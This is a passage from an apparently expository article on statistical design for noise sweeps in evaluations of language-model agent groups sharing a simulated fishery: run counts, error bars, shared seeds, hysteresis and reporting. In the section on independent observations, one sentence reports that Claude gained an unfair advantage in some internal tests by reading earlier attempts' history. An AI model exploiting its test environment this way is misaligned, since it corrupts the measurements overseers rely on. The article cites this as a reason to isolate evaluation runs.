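| Chance of a bad month | Ten-ton group | Eight-ton group | Cautious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |
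| 1% | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 10% | 35% | 94% | 100% |
| 20% | 11% | 77% | 100% |

One bad month ruins the ten-ton group. It finds 75 tons instead of 100, takes 50, finds 50 the next month and empties the lake. The eight-ton group recovers from a single bad month, but two in a row leave it with 75 tons, less than the 80 it needs to keep catching 40 a month, so the stock declines to nothing. The cautious group never finds fewer than 75 tons.

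Language-model agents don't follow such fixed rules, so an evaluator has to estimate a table like this by running the same evaluation at several noise levels, which is called a noise sweep.

### Choosing the noise

The best source of noise for an evaluation is a log of deployment failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Logs can also supply error rates if they record successes too. Ten lost messages are a 1% loss rate if the agents sent 1,000 messages, but 0.01% if they sent 100,000.

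Errors may come in clusters, so an average error rate is not enough. Suppose 10% of months are bad in the long run, but the bad months always come in pairs. The ten-ton group's chance of survival rises from 35% to 58%, because bad spells are rarer and a second bad month does it no further harm. The eight-ton group's chance falls from 94% to 68%.

Noise can make resources scarcer as well as less predictable. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) describes a GovSim-style simulation in which the regrowth factor varies at random between 1 and 3. Its average is still 2, but the resource can't exceed its capacity, so the extra growth in good months can't fully make up for the bad ones. In the 100-ton lake, the cautious group's average catch after the first month would drop from 50 tons to 37.5. If groups of agents collapsed more often under this noise,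 the smaller harvest might be the reason. The evaluator could check by adding a deterministic lake in which the fish always multiply by 1.75, which gives the cautious group the same average catch.

A deterministic lake assumes that all error rates are zero, which usually matches the logs less well than a noise model does. The choice of noise model can still be arbitrary when the logs leave the pattern of errors unclear. In that case, the evaluator can test two plausible patterns and see whether the conclusion changes.

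### Levels, starting conditions and group sizes

A sweep should include zero, a very small level, the level estimated from the logs, and at least one higher level in case the logs are incomplete. The very small level can reveal behaviour that changes as soon as there is any noise, as happens with two tit-for-tat players. This level needs a few long runs instead of many short ones, because at q = 0.1%, about 99% of twelve-month runs contain no bad month.

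Starting conditions need to vary too. The ten-ton group fails even in a deterministic lake if it starts with 98 tons, so an evaluator might draw the starting stock at random between 90 and 100. In a test of opinions, the starting majority should also vary, because some groups of language models can start from the same split and end on either side.

If a group grows from five agents to ten but the lake stays the same size, fish also become scarcer. Keeping capacity at 20 tons per agent avoids this. Evaluators also have to choose whether to hold the error rate constant per agent or per group. If each agent has a 1% chance of catching the wrong amount in any month, a group of five makes at least one error in 5% of months and a group of fifty in 39%. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* covers groups of three and five agents, which is a narrow range given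 how strongly the critical noise level depends on population size in some opinion models.

### How long a run should last

A run must be long enough for a disturbance to occur and for its consequences to appear. To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad month, a run must last 59 months if q, the chance that a given month is bad, is 5%, and 299 months if q is 1%. It must then continue long enough to show the effects. For example, the eight-ton group empties the lake five months after the first of two consecutive bad months, if the later months are good.

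GovSim's twelve-month limit is short for testing rare errors. With q at 5%, the eight-ton group's chance of keeping the lake alive drops from 98% over one year to 76% over ten years, and the ten-ton group's chance drops from 60% to 0.2%.

When long runs cost too much, an evaluator can start some runs just after a disturbance, for example with 75 tons in the lake. These runs measure how well the group recovers, but the evaluator has to use the logs to find out how often the group would need to recover.

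### Why averages mislead

A group that lasts twelve months in half its runs and two months in the other half averages seven months, the same as a group that always lasts seven. The two groups need different remedies, because the first sometimes overfishes from the start and the second always declines gradually.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives survival in its version of GovSim as a percentage of the twelve-round limit. Both groups above would score 58%. The percentage is a reasonable summary, but readers also need the distribution of results. A report can list every result if there are 20 runs, or show a histogram for each noise level if there are 500.

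Evaluators should also report how many runs ended in each regime. They should define the regimes in writing before seeing the results, because definitions written afterwards can make a chance cluster of runs look like a discovery. For the fishery, the regimes might be a lake that survives with a steady catch, a lake that survives while some agents take nearly everything, and a lake that collapses.

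### How many runs are enough?

To have a 95% chance of seeing a regime at least once, when it occurs in a share f of runs, an evaluator needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, an evaluator needs 59 independent runs if the failure occurs in 5% of runs, and 299 if it occurs in 1%. If a failure never appears in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence.

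| Runs | Chance of missing a regime that occurs in 5% of runs | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 500 | Under 0.1% | 0.6% |

Five runs per setting are still common. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), another study of language-model agents that share a resource, uses five, as do Piatti and colleagues.

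Comparing two noise levels takes a different calculation. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, found that cooperative outcomes fell from 47% to 23% when noise was added to mostly aggressive populations using Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies. With n runs at each level, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.47 × 0.53 + 0.23 × 0.77) / n].

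With the study's 500 runs per condition, the standard error of the measured fall is 2.9 points, so the true fall is probably between 18 and 30 points. With 20 runs per condition, the standard error would be 14.6 points, and the same result would be consistent with anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 53. About 60 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one measured. For a fall from 50% to 40%, the same chance would require about 390 runs per condition.

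These numbers are much higher than those Bjarnason and colleagues give for coding agents, where nine runs per agent are enough to detect an improvement of two percentage points. Each of their runs covers 500 tasks, so the score typically varies by only about 1.5 points from run to run. A single lake either survives or collapses, so the standard deviation can be up to 50 points.

It is even harder to show that one model is less sensitive to noise than another, because the evaluator has to compare two differences. In balanced populations, noise reduced cooperative outcomes by an average of 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only 100 runs per condition, and the same kind of calculation gives a standard error of more than 4 points for the gap between the two effects. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the apparent improvement is not statistically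 significant.

Choosing the number of runs was a problem before language models. Secchi and Seri (2016) reviewed agent-based simulations, mostly in management research, and found that most studies had too few runs to detect the effects being tested, while some had too many. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a report should state the size of an effect as well as whether chance could explain it.

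A large sweep also produces false alarms. If an evaluator tests five kinds of noise at six nonzero levels and none has any effect, an average of 1.5 of the 30 comparisons will look significant at the usual 5% threshold. The evaluator can reduce this risk by naming the most important comparison in advance or by using a stricter threshold for the rest.

### What counts as an independent observation?

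Twenty runs of the fishery produce 1,200 individual catches, but only 20 independent observations of whether a group can sustain the lake's fish stock. The agents in a run share the same fish and read one another's messages, so overfishing by one agent affects every later catch in that run. GovSim's over-usage measure is the fraction of catches that exceed an agent's sustainable share. To estimate its margin of error, an evaluator should calculate over-usage separately for each run and use the variation between runs. Treating all 1,200 catches as independent could make the margin far too small.

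Separate runs may not be independent. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shared memory limit can make several attempts fail together. In some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts. Each run therefore needs a fresh environment, and agents meant to be new should have no access to messages from earlier runs.

Repeating an evaluation also does little to show how far its result generalises. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. More attempts at the same questions make the estimate of the first more precise, but uncertainty about the second remains unless the benchmark includes more questions.

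The same limit applies to the 500 runs above, which drew on one set of 25 strategies for each attitude. The runs measure precisely how those strategies perform in a population of twelve, but if the model wrote 25 new ones for each attitude, the result might change by more than the 2.9-point standard error suggests.

### Separating the weather from the agents

Suppose half the lakes survive at a certain noise level. Which ones survive may depend on the weather, meaning the sequence of good and bad months, or on the agents' own randomness, so that the same weather leads to survival in one run and collapse in the next. An evaluator can find out with a crossed design, which runs every type of group several times on every weather sequence. For example, 20 sequences with five repeats each would take 100 runs per type of group.

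The share of the variance that the weather explains is

S = Var(E[Y | weather]) / Var(Y),

where Y is 1 if the lake survives and 0 if it collapses, and E[Y | weather] is the survival rate for one weather sequence. If ten sequences always lead to survival and the other ten always lead to collapse, S is 1. If every sequence leads to survival half the time, S is 0.

With only five repeats, the survival rates of the 20 sequences would differ by chance even if the weather had no effect, and S would appear to be about 20%. The evaluator has to subtract this chance variation. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) reports that eFAST, an established method of sensitivity analysis, makes a similar error by attributing some of a simulation's randomness to its parameters.

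NIST recommends statistical models called generalised linear mixed models, which make this kind of separation. In one of its examples, language models scored about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set on formal logic. Their scores varied less between attempts on the table questions and less between questions on the formal logic set, a difference that the averages alone would not show.

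With the same number of runs, repeating weather sequences makes the estimate of the overall survival rate less precise. If weather and agents contribute equally to the variance, running 20 sequences five times each gives a standard error of 8.7 points. Running 100 different sequences once each would reduce that to 5 points. An evaluator who needs only the overall rate should therefore use new weather in every run.

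### Shared seeds and their limits

Comparisons between groups become more precise when both groups face the same weather. For M pairs of runs, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M.

If the results of two runs that share the same weather have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, then 20 such pairs measure the difference between them as precisely as 100 pairs with unrelated weather. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes meaningful reductions in variance from this kind of pairing in disease simulations.

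Using the same seed does not guarantee the same weather. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that most programs draw random numbers in order from a single sequence. Suppose the fishery program draws one number per message to decide whether the message gets lost, and one per month to set the weather. If an agent in one run sends an extra message in March, every later draw in that run shifts by one place, and April's weather may change from good to bad.

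Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "regrowth, month 4". The weather in month 4 then stays the same however many messages the agents send. This also helps with a noise sweep. If a month is bad whenever its number is below q, every month that is bad at q = 1% is also bad at q = 5%, so raising the noise only adds bad months.

Buffalo and colleagues also suggest a placebo test. In the fishery, an evaluator could run scripted agents with message loss switched on but its probability set to zero, and check that nothing else changes. If the weather changes, the program isn't keeping the random numbers for message loss separate from those for weather.

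Giving two runs the same environmental noise does not make their agents behave the same way. Once the agents' conversations diverge, the remaining correlation between the runs comes mainly from the shared noise and may be small. Sharing the noise still makes the comparison fair, but the evaluator should calculate the correlation from a pilot before relying on it to reduce the number of runs.

### Does past noise leave a mark?

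A group that has lived through bad months may behave differently once conditions improve, an effect called hysteresis. To test for it, an evaluator can raise the noise in stages, for example from 0 to 5%, 10% and 20%, and then lower it through the same levels. If behaviour at 5% differs between the way up and the way down, the group's history may matter.

De Marzo and colleagues found hysteresis in groups of 50 language-model agents by varying the number of stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, rather than the noise. On one topic, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the opposite opinion, and the group kept that opinion after the experimenters removed them. On another topic, the group returned to its original opinion even after the experimenters added and removed 225 stubborn agents.

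In the fishery, a collapsed lake never recovers, so a simple sweep of noise levels would show hysteresis in the fish even if the agents had not changed. The evaluator should therefore restock the lake at the start of each stage and let the agents keep their memories. Agents may also change because they gain experience, so the test needs comparison groups that spend the same total time at a constant noise level.

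A common measure of hysteresis is the area between the curves measured as noise rises and as it falls. *Non-Markovian Collective Motion from Self-Regulated Perceptual Dynamics* (2025), a study of simulated moving agents, notes that this area depends on how long the system has to settle at each level. If the noise changes too quickly, a group that is merely slow to adjust will appear to have hysteresis. Because the area is calculated from absolute differences, which cannot cancel out, chance alone also makes it positive. An evaluator should compare it with the area measured in groups whose noise stayed constant.

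Several sweeps are better than one. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a mathematical model of how people adopt AI in which random fluctuations in a finite population can trigger a sudden change before the expected threshold, so the level at which a single group changes is partly due to chance. The agents' own randomness can also hide hysteresis. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* (2025) reports hysteresis in simulated Q-learners only at low temperatures, where they explore little, so the test should use the sampling temperature planned for deployment.

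### Searching for thresholds and interactions

An evaluator can save runs by starting with widely spaced noise levels and adding new ones where the results change most. For the ten-ton group, survival falls from 60% at q = 5% to 35% at 10%, so the next level to try is 7.5%, where the true rate is 46%. With 100 runs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points. The evaluator would then know that survival crosses 50% near 7.5%, but locating the point more exactly (it is 6.7%) would take both more levels and more runs at each. This search assumes that survival changes in only one direction as noise increases, so the evaluator should also test a few levels elsewhere to check that it does.

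Testing every combination of several kinds of noise quickly becomes impractical. Five kinds at six levels each give 7,776 combinations. *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?* (ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg, 2016) compared three methods on simulated agents that harvest a renewable resource, and found that none gave a complete picture. It recommends starting with an extended form of changing one factor at a time, because this helps uncover the model's mechanisms.

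An evaluation that changes only one factor at a time cannot detect interactions between factors. Suppose a lake survives in 95% of clean runs, 90% with message loss, 90% with bad months and 50% with both. If the two effects added up, survival with both would be 85%, so the interaction lowers it by another 35 points. This could happen if the agents normally use messages to agree on smaller catches after a bad month.

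*Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) outlines the usual range of methods, from screening that takes little computation and ranks the factors to Sobol' indices, which divide the variance among factors and their interactions. The ratio S for the weather is the simplest index of this kind. For language-model agents, a practical compromise is to screen each kind of noise separately, then test the few most important kinds together, along with any pair that might do harm only when combined.

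### Is it worth the cost?

A sweep of six noise levels with 60 runs at each takes 360 runs. At the $5 per run that Piatti and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o in 2024, the sweep would cost $1,800, compared with $25 for five runs. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs burden academic groups, but argue that decisions based on misleading results cost more in the long term.

An evaluator can do much of the exploration with cheaper agents. Bharadwaj and colleagues played 200 twelve-month episodes for each seed in their version of the fishery, which is practical because their agents use tables of values instead of language models. Runs with such agents can show which noise levels make the lake hard to manage and whether the program works as intended. The evaluator still has to run the most informative levels with language models to learn how they respond. Testing them at only zero,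 the expected level and one higher level would halve the cost to $900.

Another way to save money is to turn on every kind of noise at once, each at its expected level. If the results over enough runs hardly differ from those without the noise, testing each kind separately is less urgent, although the effects of two kinds could still cancel each other out.

### When noise makes the task impossible

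*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that test environments must be deterministic, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent or the environment caused a failure. Its example is BrowseComp, a benchmark in which agents search the live web. When other researchers replaced the live web with a fixed collection of pages, they found that many of the original tasks had become impossible because websites had changed or disappeared.

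This is a strong argument against uncontrolled change, but it applies less to seeded noise, because the evaluator can check that the task remains possible. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes all the checks. In the fishery, the cautious group's rule can act as the reference solution. It prevents a collapse at every noise level in the table, so noise alone does not make one inevitable.

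A reference also shows how much harder noise makes a task. At q = 10%, the cautious group catches an average of 572.5 tons in a year, compared with 600 tons without noise. If a group of language-model agents catches 500 tons, it achieves 83% of the reference result without noise and 87% with it, so the same catch is a slightly better performance in the noisy lake.

*DECODE* (Prado, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of scoring for programs that plan how to collect consumer debts. It simulates borrowers with three levels of random change and scores each program as a percentage of a reference result for that level. With noise, the reference is a good planner that knows the borrowers' true state but may not be the best possible one. The highest noise level also has lower repayment rates, so comparing it with the noiseless version does not isolate the effect of noise.

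Some impossible settings are still useful if the evaluator labels them as impossible. Rehm did this with the harshest declining lake, which was meant to show what sacrifices the agents would make.

### What a report should disclose

NIST urges evaluators to state the assumptions behind their statistics. A report on a noise sweep should also give readers:

- each kind of noise, its rate, whether errors cluster, and the evidence for these choices
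- what the agents knew about the noise
- the number and length of runs at each level, including zero
- what varied between runs, such as starting stock, weather, group size and wording, and what stayed fixed
- the result of every run, with the definition of each regime
- how a reference policy performed at each level
- which runs crashed or were left out, and why
- the code and seeds needed to replay the disturbances
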